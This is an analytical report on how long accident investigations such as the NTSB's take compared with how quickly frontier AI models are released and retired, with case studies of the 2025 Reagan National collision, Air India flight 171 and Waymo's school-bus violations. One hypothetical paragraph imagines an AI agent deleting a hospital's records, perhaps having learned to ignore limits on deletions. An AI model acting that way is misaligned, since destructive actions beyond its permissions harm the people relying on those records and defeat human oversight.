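# How long accident investigations take compared with how fast frontier AI models are replaced

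## How long investigations take and how often models are replaced

Specialised public bodies investigate serious transport accidents, and a full investigation of a major accident commonly takes one to two years. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) release a new leading model every few months and withdraw many of the old ones after about a year. An investigation of an AI accident that took as long as an air crash inquiry could therefore finish when nobody outside the company could still run the model involved. How much this matters depends on where the cause lay and on what the investigators were able to preserve.

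An investigation board is a permanent public body, separate from the regulator, that finds the causes of accidents without assigning legal blame. The best-known example is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress created within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made independent of it in 1974. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected accidents involving roads, railways, ships, pipelines and commercial spacecraft. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. Its staff, which numbered 416 in September 2025, includes engineers, chemists, metallurgists and specialists in human performance, and takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year.

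The NTSB can subpoena evidence, take depositions and hold public hearings, but it cannot regulate an industry or bring an enforcement action. It closes a case with a statement of probable cause and safety recommendations, which the recipients may decline. Its separation from the regulator matters because the regulator may have contributed to the accident, for instance by approving the design that failed. The separation also leaves the board with almost no power to make anyone act, so it depends on its reputation for being right, which is a good reason not to announce a cause early.

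### Where the time goes

Investigators first collect the evidence that will not last. The NTSB keeps staff on call at all hours and sends teams to the scene to document wreckage, recover recorders and interview witnesses. This work can be slow for purely physical reasons. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, the helicopter remained in the Potomac for eight days.

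Investigators then test the evidence. The NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* describes a materials laboratory that works out whether a part or structure contributed to the accident, a division that extracts data from flight recorders, and another that reconstructs the accident with laser scans and video. Staff must next work out the cause from these facts. Specialists in air traffic control, engines, maintenance and human performance each examine the evidence in their own field, and the staff must rule out rival explanations as well as support the one they favour. They also ask why nobody caught the failure earlier, which means looking beyond the wreckage at training records and management decisions.

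Manufacturers, airlines and other agencies that lend technical staff to an NTSB investigation as parties may then submit their own proposed findings. When other countries have an interest in an air accident, international rules give them 60 days to comment on the draft report. Finally, the board members review the reports on major accidents and vote to approve them, usually at a public meeting. Office directors approve the simpler reports under delegated authority.

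Parts of an investigation would take less time for a language model than for an aircraft. Investigators would have no wreckage to recover, and with a working copy of the model they could repeat a test thousands of times in an afternoon. The comments and the vote would take as long as they do for an aircraft, and the questions about management probably would too.

### How long boards take

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international norm for aviation investigations. The preliminary report is due within 30 days and gives the established facts, normally without a conclusion about cause. The final report, a full account with findings, cause and recommendations, should follow within 12 months if possible. A state that takes longer must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

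As a performance measure, the NTSB reports the average age of its open investigations. In fiscal year 2024 this was 240 days, according to the NTSB's *FY 2025* (2025) performance plan, with railroad cases the oldest at 307 days and aviation cases at 244. The NTSB's *FY 25-26 Performance Measure Definitions* (2025) explains that the agency counts the days since the accident for every unfinished case, so the average understates how long these investigations will take in total. The average also dips every autumn, when new cases from summer flying accidents enter the count.

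The same documents do allow a rough estimate of completion time. On 30 September 2024 the NTSB had 1,323 open investigations, 1,221 of them in aviation. If a queue is neither growing nor shrinking, the average wait in years equals the number of cases in the queue divided by the number that enter each year. With about 1,300 new cases a year, the average wait is roughly 12 months. Dividing instead by the 1,436 reports the board adopted in 2025, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, gives 11 months. The average mostly reflects aviation cases, many of them accidents involving small private aircraft.

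Major accidents take longer to investigate, and they are the better comparison for a serious AI incident. A panel covering an unused exit blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 on 5 January 2024, and the NTSB met to determine the cause on 24 June 2025, nearly 18 months later. The containership *Dali* brought down Baltimore's Key Bridge on 26 March 2024, and the investigation lasted until 18 November 2025, almost 20 months. The NTSB took a year to investigate the Reagan National collision, which killed 67 people. For fiscal year 2026, it aimed to have no surface transport case older than two years and no regional aviation case older than 18 months. A draft strategic plan commits it to delivering findings faster by the end of fiscal year 2028. Based on these cases and targets, 12, 18 and 24 months are reasonable benchmarks for a quick, an ordinary and a slow major investigation.

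### How often developers replace their models

Release cadence here means the usual interval between a developer's successive flagship models. The table below covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from June 2025. OpenAI's release dates come from its *Changelog* where it covers the month, and otherwise from endoflife.date, a volunteer-edited tracker. Its shutdown dates come from its own schedule. For Google, the table uses the company's dated log of releases and shutdowns up to 13 October 2026.

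Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the earliest date on which each model may retire, which is about a year after its release. For example, an earlier version listed 5 August 2026 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Opus 4.1, whose full name includes the date 5 August 2025. The Anthropic release dates below are therefore inferred by subtracting one year from the earliest retirement dates.

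| Developer | Flagship | Released | Days since last | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – | due 11 Dec 2026 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 | due 1 Apr 2027 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 | none announced |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 84 | none announced |
| | GPT-5.5 | 24 Apr 2026 | 50 | none announced |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 76 | none announced |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | none announced |
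| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | none announced |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | – | 5 Aug 2026 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 | not before 24 Nov 2026 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | not before 5 Feb 2027 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | not before 16 Apr 2027 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | not before 28 May 2027 |
| | Claude Fable, June version | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | not before 9 Jun 2027 |
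| | Claude Fable, September version | 1 Sep 2026 | 84 | not before 1 Sep 2027 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 69 | not before 9 Nov 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | – | existing users only since 18 Sep 2026 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 154 | 9 Mar 2026 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 19 Feb 2026 | 93 | none announced |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 236 | none announced |

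Deciding what counts as a flagship takes some judgement. The table lists each developer's top general-purpose models and leaves out cheaper and specialised ones, such as OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex and the Opus models that Anthropic continued to release below the Fable line. This choice matters most for Google, which released four models in its faster Flash series during the 236 days before Gemini 4 Argon and presented the first of them as a frontier model. Counting those four would cut Google's median interval from 154 days to 63.

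The median across all 17 intervals is 75 days. At each developer's own median, the number of new flagships that would appear during an investigation, rounded, is:

| Developer | Median interval | In 12 months | In 18 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75 days | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 70 days | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Google | 154 days | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The 12-month column matches the actual releases. OpenAI released five newer flagships in the year after GPT-5, and Anthropic released five in the year after Opus 4.1. The other two columns are projections from a record of less than 18 months and assume that developers keep up the same pace.

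If an accident had happened on the day GPT-5 came out, an investigation as long as the one into flight 1282 would report on 25 January 2027, about six weeks after OpenAI plans to shut GPT-5 down. At least seven newer flagship models would have come out by then. An investigation as long as the Reagan National one would have finished in August 2026, when five newer flagships had come out but anyone could still test GPT-5.

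### Four ways a model can change or disappear

An old flagship can remain available after a new one is released. OpenAI has released five flagships since GPT-5.2 and has not announced a retirement date for it, so an investigator could still query it a year after its release. However, its faults can hurt fewer people once newer flagships are available.

A developer can also change a live model without changing its name, and sometimes without an announcement. OpenAI offers developers a model called "chat-latest", which points to whatever version ChatGPT is currently using. OpenAI released or updated it on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. The log entries for those dates do not describe how the model's behaviour changed. Someone trying in early June to reproduce an incident from mid-May would have been testing a different model under the same name. When a developer logs nothing, outsiders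 can only compare the model's old and new answers.

Model retirement is the developer's withdrawal of a model from users, after which outsiders can no longer run it. Developers rarely withdraw a model everywhere at once. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but outside software can keep using it until April 2027. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models but warns that previews may get as little as two weeks, and it reserves the right to retire models faster where safety or compliance requires it. That exception is a problem for investigators, because a model that has just caused an accident is the one most likely to fall under it.

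Requests to a retired OpenAI or Anthropic model fail, but Google has redirected requests for several retired models to their successors. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October, 56 days later, every request for that model went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An investigator who missed Google's notice of the change would collect all their results from the wrong model.

Some models are never released to the public. A developer may train a model, use it internally and replace it, and an accident can happen before it is replaced. In that case, there is no release date to count from, and the notice periods above do not apply. Outsiders never had access to the model, so the investigation depends from the start on what the developer has kept and is willing or obliged to hand over.

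### What can go out of date

The finding is the board's statement of what happened and why. Even a correct finding stops being useful once it no longer describes anything in operation. How soon that happens depends on the kind of cause. A version-specific cause disappears when the developer replaces the model or software version. A persistent cause lies in training methods, testing, staffing or management, and carries over to later models. In the flight 1282 investigation, the NTSB found that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. That finding lost little of its usefulness over the eighteen months the investigation took, because it pointed to a failure of quality control in manufacturing, and an airliner type stays in production and service for decades.

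Evidence often becomes unavailable before an investigation would end. Gemini 3.7 Flash was available for longer than the 30 days that Annex 13 allows for a preliminary report, but for less than the 12 months it allows for a final report. Retiring a model does not necessarily destroy the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to its retired models, but it has committed to preserving the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so the evidence still exists but is difficult to access.

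A recommendation goes out of date when there is nothing left to apply it to. Advice to retrain GPT-5 would be pointless after December 2026. Advice on how OpenAI should test its models before release would still be useful, though delay would make it less so. If it had arrived a year after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI could have applied it to GPT-6 Astra but not to the five flagship models released in between.

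## Two air crashes of 2025: preliminary reports and urgent recommendations

The NTSB's investigation of the Reagan National collision took a year, but the board published its first results after six weeks, and the regulator acted on the most important of them within three days. Six weeks is shorter than the typical 75 days between a developer's flagship AI models, so these early results are the part of an air crash investigation most likely to keep pace with AI development.

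On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, was about to land on runway 33 when it collided with an army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. The helicopter was flying south along Route 4, an official helicopter route that followed the river's east bank past the airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, so the NTSB was investigating one of the organisations it would later have to persuade to act on its recommendations.

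| Date | Event | Days after the collision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Jan 2025 | NTSB on-call team responds | 1 |
| 31 Jan 2025 | FAA temporarily bans most helicopters from the river near the airport | 2 |
| 11 Mar 2025 | NTSB issues its preliminary report and two urgent recommendations | 41 |
| 14 Mar 2025 | FAA announces the permanent closure of part of Route 4 | 44 |
| 30 Jul–1 Aug 2025 | NTSB holds a public hearing | 182–184 |
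| 23 Jan 2026 | FAA writes the helicopter ban into its regulations | 359 |
| 27 Jan 2026 | Board members vote on the cause and the final recommendations | 363 |
| 27 Jul 2026 | NTSB chair complains that many safety gaps remain open | 544 |
| 7 Dec 2026 | Congressional committees agree on a safety bill | 677 |

### The on-call team and the preliminary report

The NTSB learned of the collision at about 21:00, some twelve minutes after it happened. Specialists take turns on call for its Go-Team, so the agency does not have to recruit investigators after an accident. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the investigators split into 14 groups covering subjects such as air traffic control, helicopter operations, engines and flight recorders. Thirteen outside parties took part, including the FAA, the Army, the airline, the helicopter's manufacturer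 and the unions for pilots and controllers.

Some evidence was lost before the team arrived. Federal rules call for alcohol tests within two hours of an accident and drug tests within four. The FAA tested the controllers for drugs late and never tested them for alcohol. The NTSB could therefore report only that it had found no sign of impairment and that the missing tests had substantially limited the evidence. People already on site have to collect evidence that lasts only two hours, because a team that arrives the next day is too late.

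The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* came out on 11 March, 11 days past the international norm of 30 days. It uses the recorders and radar to set out the last minutes of both flights almost second by second. The controller had told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to runway 33, but the word "circling" was missing from the helicopter's recording. Seventeen seconds before impact, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds at that moment, which may have blocked the instruction. The helicopter was at 278 feet when it hit the jet, on a stretch of the route with a 200-foot limit.

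The investigators did not conclude from these facts that the pilots of the helicopter were at fault, and they had reason to doubt the helicopter's altitude readings. About four minutes before the collision, one pilot said they were at 300 feet and the other said 400, and neither mentioned the difference. One set of altitude readings on the helicopter's recorder was also plainly wrong. The NTSB wrote that it still had to find out whether the fault was limited to the recorder or also affected other systems. It kept the altimeters and parts of the air-pressure system for testing.

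### What the urgent recommendations asked for

An urgent recommendation is a call for immediate action that a board issues before its investigation is finished. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the board uses one when it believes "a critical safety issue must be addressed without delay" (Capital News Service, *On NTSB recommendations, FAA closes helicopter route near DC airport*, 2025).

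The board made two such recommendations, both to the FAA. It asked the agency to ban helicopters from about four miles of Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off from runway 15, which is the same runway used in the opposite direction. It also asked for an alternative helicopter route for times when that stretch was closed.

The NTSB's ten-page *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) set out the case for its urgent recommendations, starting with the geometry of the two flight paths. A helicopter flying over the east bank at its maximum permitted altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. The gap shrank further if the helicopter strayed towards the middle of the river or the jet came in slightly low. The route had no defined side boundaries, so a crew could stray without breaking any rule.

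The board then used existing records to show that helicopters and airliners had come close to one another. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners made 944,179 take-offs and landings under instrument rules at the airport. A helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Reports going back to 2011 showed that at least once a month, on average, a helicopter had come close enough to trigger an airliner's automatic instruction to climb or descend.

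The NTSB also considered the drawbacks of its proposed ban. Runway 33 handled about 4% of arrivals and runway 15 about 5% of departures, so the ban would seldom apply. But police and Coast Guard helicopters relied on the route, and making them wait in the air would add to the controllers' work. The second recommendation was meant to address this problem.

Very little of this evidence came from the accident itself. The board needed to show only that a serious hazard existed and that the FAA could remove it without undue burden. It could do that without knowing what the helicopter's pilots had seen, what their instruments had shown or whether the controller had made a mistake. The conclusion has also held up. The board reprinted both findings in the final report ten months later and changed little more than the tense in the one about separation.

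The method depends on someone having recorded the near misses. The FAA had years of data on them but had not acted on the pattern. A board making an equally quick case about an AI model would need records of similar failures that happened to do no harm, and most of those records would belong to the developer.

### How quickly the regulator acted

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accepted the recommendations within hours. Three days later, the FAA (2025) announced that it was permanently closing the stretch of Route 4 that the board had named. The closure applied regardless of which runways were in use, which was more than the board had asked for. On 2 May, the NTSB closed the first recommendation and noted that the FAA had exceeded it.

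The three-day response somewhat overstates what the recommendation achieved, because the FAA had already kept most helicopters away from the river since 31 January under a temporary notice, then due to expire at the end of March. The board's recommendation helped turn this temporary restriction into a permanent closure. Putting the wider restriction into regulation took much longer. The FAA's *Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA)* (2026) took effect on 23 January 2026, 318 days after the urgent recommendations and four days before the board voted on the cause. Even then, the FAA skipped the usual prior public consultation so that the temporary ban would not lapse.

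The FAA has been slower to act on the second recommendation. It promised in March 2025 to work on an alternative route. In January 2026 it sent the NTSB a list of changes to routes and zones, but it had not yet given its final response. In its *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*, the FAA claims that it immediately addressed both recommendations, but that description fits only the first. The agency can close a route with a notice and a new chart, but to design a replacement it has to negotiate with everyone who flies there. According to FLYING's *FAA, Coast Guard Disagree on D.C. Airspace Safety*, the Coast Guard has since argued that the new airspace arrangements made flying less safe for helicopters, and the FAA replies that the data do not support this.

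The fix was also narrow. On 1 May 2025, an army Black Hawk heading for the Pentagon came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically of another airliner, according to FOX 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*. The aircraft were north-northwest of the airport, away from the closed stretch of Route 4. An urgent recommendation addresses the hazard that investigators can already demonstrate, but it may leave related hazards nearby.

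### What took the rest of the year

The altimeter findings show why the board was right to wait before naming a cause. A barometric altimeter works out altitude from air pressure, and engineers allow a small error in each part of the system. In the Black Hawk these errors could add up, and the external fuel tanks made the pressure readings even less accurate. The NTSB concluded that the crew probably saw an altitude about 100 feet below the true one, so they would have believed they were under the 200-foot limit when they were well above it. By January the investigators had traced much of the excess altitude, which had looked like carelessness in March, to a route whose limits were too tight for the pilots' instruments. Neither the FAA nor the Army had noticed the mismatch.

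The investigators also reconstructed what each crew could have seen. Five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark, and from the helicopter they looked like little more than points of light. The instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight, but the NTSB found that he had probably been looking at a different aircraft.

The investigation also ruled out two plausible explanations, a staff shortage and the helicopter's missing location signal. The control tower was below its target staffing level, but enough people were on duty that evening to handle helicopters and airplanes separately. The supervisor had not separated the two jobs, so one controller was doing both. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, the standard system for doing so, but the NTSB found that this made no difference because radar was tracking the helicopter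 and the jet had no equipment to receive the signal.

The board spent part of its three-day public hearing questioning FAA and Army officials about why the route had stayed where it was. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers had proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. They later suggested marking dangerous spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA rejected this because its charting rules reserved "hotspots" for movements on the ground. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had carried out the required annual reviews of the chart. Some FAA employees feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired. The FAA also repeatedly failed to hand over information it had agreed to provide.

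When the board met on 27 January 2026, it named the FAA's placement of the helicopter route close to a runway approach as the first element of the probable cause. It then listed the agency's failure to review the route or act on warnings, and its overreliance on pilots to keep clear of each other by sight. The board also cited the crew's failure to stay clear, the overloaded tower team and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about altimeter error. It had identified the central hazard within six weeks of the crash, but needed the other ten and a half months to explain why the hazard had lasted so long and how the pilots had come to fly into it.

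The final report contains 74 new findings and reprints the two from March as numbers 75 and 76. Homendy later referred to 75 findings, which matches neither total. The board made 50 new recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army. Staff had gone into the meeting with 48, according to KTVZ.

A year was fast for an investigation of this size. The NTSB assigned 50 to 60 people to it, according to Homendy's testimony, reported in FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*. That is roughly one in eight of the agency's staff. They gathered 19,000 pages of evidence and worked through the longest government shutdown in US history. Board member Todd Inman noted in the final report that staff had been told to finish on an expedited timeline. The NTSB could not do this for several major accidents at once, and an AI investigation board would probably be smaller.

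### From recommendation to action

In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, issued 181 days after the vote, Homendy (2026) complained that "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps". The delay was by then half as long as the investigation. She credited Congress with significant steps but pointed out that it had left for its summer recess without passing a final bill.

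The main dispute concerned ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots of a possible collision. The NTSB (2026) simulated the accident with this equipment on the jet and found that the crew would have received their first warning 59 seconds before impact, compared with about 19 seconds from the jet's existing system. The existing system's spoken alert only repeated the word "traffic", while the simulated one included the helicopter's direction and distance.

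The NTSB had been asking for ADS-B In since 2008. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to start work on a requirement, then repealed the instruction in 2018 before the agency had issued any rule. In November 2024, less than three months before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB again that its existing requirements were adequate. At the hearing the following summer, a senior FAA official said the agency now supported requiring the equipment.

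After the collision, the two chambers of Congress backed different bills. The Senate passed one in December 2025 that failed in the House, and the House passed its own in April 2026 (WTOP, *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress*, 2026). The NTSB had opposed the first draft of the House bill as too weak but endorsed a revised text in March. Leaders of four committees announced a final agreement on 7 December 2026, but both chambers still had to vote on it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). Aircraft would have until 2031 to comply (Blair, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane crash*, 2026).

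Inman wants the equipment but thinks some of the delay is unavoidable. In his statement in the NTSB final report, he said that the equipment is hard to install on many older airliners, that attackers can jam or fake the signals, and that international rules conflict. He compared the equipment with a system for preventing train collisions that Congress ordered in 2008 and railways finished installing in 2020. Homendy in effect answered such doubts when she told the Senate that American Airlines had retrofitted aircraft for about $50,000 each. Both may be right, since equipment that works on one airline's aircraft can still take years to reach every fleet.

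If the 2031 deadline holds, it will come 23 years after the NTSB first asked for ADS-B In, and the investigation will account for one of those years. A faster investigation would have done little to get this recommendation carried out sooner. The same would apply to an AI investigation whose main recommendation needed a new law. The congressional agreement in December came 314 days after the board's vote in January, and an AI developer working at the median pace would have released four new flagship models in between.

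### Air India flight 171

The second crash shows that an early report can cause trouble even when it is factual. Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its preliminary report 30 days later, on 12 July.

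Each engine on a 787 has a fuel switch that the pilots set to RUN before the flight and to CUTOFF after it. The switch locks in position, and a pilot has to lift it to move it. The bureau reported that both switches went from RUN to CUTOFF about three seconds after take-off, one second apart, and that the engines then lost power. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. About ten seconds after the first switch moved, the switches began to return to RUN. The engines started to relight, but the aircraft was too low to recover.

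The bureau paraphrased the exchange instead of giving a transcript, and did not say which pilot had asked the question. It also did not say whether a person had moved the switches or, if so, whether they did it deliberately. It mentioned a 2018 FAA bulletin warning that the locking mechanism on some Boeing fuel switches might be disengaged. Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections because they were optional. The bureau made no recommendations to operators of the aircraft or its engines at that stage.

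Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that US officials' early assessment suggested the captain had moved the switches. One pilots' group in India complained that the report's tone suggested a bias towards pilot error, and another condemned speculation about suicide as reckless. The Indian bureau asked the press not to jump to conclusions, and Homendy called the media reports premature and speculative. In November 2025, when the captain's father asked India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry, the official investigation was still open and had not determined who or what moved the switches.

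The two preliminary reports contained similar material, including pilots' remarks from the cockpit and unexplained events in the last seconds of flight. In Washington, investigators could also identify a hazard that the FAA could remove, whoever had made a mistake that night. In India, almost everything investigators published related to one unanswered question about two pilots who had died. An early report can safely state facts and identify hazards that exist whatever the cause turns out to be, but it should leave the cause for later. The Indian case also shows that investigators need to select facts carefully, because a partial account of a conversation can suggest a cause they have not established.

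Suppose an AI agent deleted a hospital's records. Within weeks, an investigation board could report what the agent had done and that nothing in the system required a human to approve deletions. The hospital and the developer could add an approval step immediately, even if the developer had already replaced the model. The board would need longer to establish whether the agent had misread an instruction or had learned in training to ignore limits on deletions.

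## Waymo and school buses: investigating software that changes during the inquiry

The NTSB is already investigating a system that was partly learned from data and that its maker keeps updating. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, operates in Austin, Texas, where drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its red lights or stop arm. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in the autumn of 2025. The company installed a software fix in November, but more violations followed. The NTSB opened its investigation about two months after the fix.

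| Date | Event | Software on Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | School year starts in Austin and the first violations occur | Mostly older releases |
| 22 Sep 2025 | Waymo car drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta | Faulty release in wide use |
| 17 Oct 2025 | Road safety regulator opens an inquiry | Faulty release |
| 5–17 Nov 2025 | Waymo installs a fix | Mixed |
| 1 Dec 2025 | Another violation in Austin | Fixed release |
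| 10 Dec 2025 | Waymo files a recall | Fixed release |
| 12 Jan 2026 | Violation that the NTSB later describes in detail | Fixed release or later |
| Late Jan 2026 | NTSB opens its investigation | Fixed release or later |
| 3 Mar 2026 | NTSB issues its preliminary report | Fixed release or later |
| 25 Mar 2026 | Violation that the NTSB adds to its investigation | Fixed release or later |
| 6 Nov 2026 | Regulator opens a new inquiry into the fix itself | Fixed release or later |

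### The fault Waymo found

Cameras on Austin's school buses film vehicles that pass illegally. In November 2025, the school district, Austin ISD (2025), told Waymo that it had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and, unlike the NTSB, can order a recall. It opened its inquiry because of the Atlanta incident, in which the car passed close to children getting off the bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency had only that incident on file but thought earlier ones were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

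Waymo's engineers identified a fault the same month, and the company later described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The software release of 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the road. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule. Every affected car had it by 17 November, so the faulty release was in wide use for about two months.

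This fault cannot explain all the Austin violations. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 cases had some other cause. The district says its first cases occurred in the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Most cars did not yet have the faulty release then.

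### A recall after the repair

In an ordinary recall, a manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA and asks owners to bring their cars in for repair. Waymo owns the affected cars and updates them remotely, so it could repair them before filing a recall. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had made a fix and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, 23 days after it had finished repairing them.

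The recall therefore removed no faulty software from the vehicles, but it produced a public filing that gives the dates of the faulty releases, the company's explanation and the date of the repair. Much of what outsiders know about the fault comes from that filing.

Waymo has also filed recalls before it had a fix. In 2026 it reported that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. While it worked on the software, it restricted operations in bad weather and changed its maps, according to NHTSA (2026). After cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving. Restrictions like these reduce the danger whichever software release a car is running. The Austin district had asked for a similar restriction, and in mid-January it was still asking Waymo to stop operating at the times when students board and leave buses.

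### Using the fix as a test

If Waymo's explanation was right and the fault had caused all the violations, they should have stopped after the fix on 17 November. The district counted five more by mid-January, for a total of 24. It had already concluded from the 1 December incident that the update had not solved the problem (FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*).

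Five of the district's original 19 violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they first appear, because the cars may have been running the old software. The district complained that these five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that updates were in place. But Waymo was still installing the fix on 14 November, the date of the last of the 19 according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

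The later violations show that the fix was incomplete or that there was another cause, but not which. It is also hard to tell how much the fix helped. Violations in Austin fell from about 1.5 a week to 0.6 in the eight weeks after the repair, but those weeks included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. Waymo also made other changes to how its cars behave around school buses in the same release, so any improvement could have come from those. A fair comparison would divide the violations by the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus, which NHTSA has asked the company to provide.

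On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 cars and will also look for the causes of the incidents since the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. That is a good reason to investigate, but the fix may still have helped, because only three months of the school year had passed before the repair was complete and almost a year had passed since. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the rates.

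### What happened on 12 January

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), came out 50 days after the incident it describes and 106 days after Waymo finished replacing the faulty release.

Just before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, a service in which people advise the cars from a distance, and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and nobody was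 hit.

Waymo's recall described a fault that made its cars wrongly move out of a bus's way. In this incident, the car stopped and sent a request for help, and a person gave it the wrong answer. The recall report does not mention remote assistance.

The table below sorts the main facts by how several software updates would affect them. The NTSB has not yet drawn conclusions from these facts.

| Fact | What it concerns | After several updates |
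|---|---|---|
| The car stopped for the bus | Driving software | Needs testing again on the current release |
| The car needed help to tell whether the signals were active | Driving software | A newer release may no longer need help |
| The car put a yes-or-no question to a remote agent | Software and procedure | Matters for as long as Waymo uses such questions |
| The agent gave the wrong answer | People and procedure | Matters until Waymo changes the agents' training, workload or equipment |
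| The car drove on after the answer | Software and procedure | Matters until Waymo changes how much authority an agent's answer has |
| Five other vehicles also passed the bus | Other drivers | Waymo's updates make no difference |

The agent's mistake is the fact most likely to stay relevant after the software changes, but the NTSB has not yet explained why it happened. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, too little time or bad instructions. Each problem would need a different remedy, and any of them might remain after a software update. NHTSA has asked Waymo for video of the remote assistance in each incident and for the criteria that agents use to decide whether a car may proceed. A finding about remote agents could also apply to other companies, since School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how the industry uses such agents.

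Waymo defends its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that the cars were safer around school buses (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). Austin has recorded thousands of violations, most of them by human drivers, but human drivers also vastly outnumber Waymo's cars, so the totals don't show which is safer. Whichever is safer, the faulty release put the same error into more than 3,000 cars, far more than one driver's bad habit could affect.

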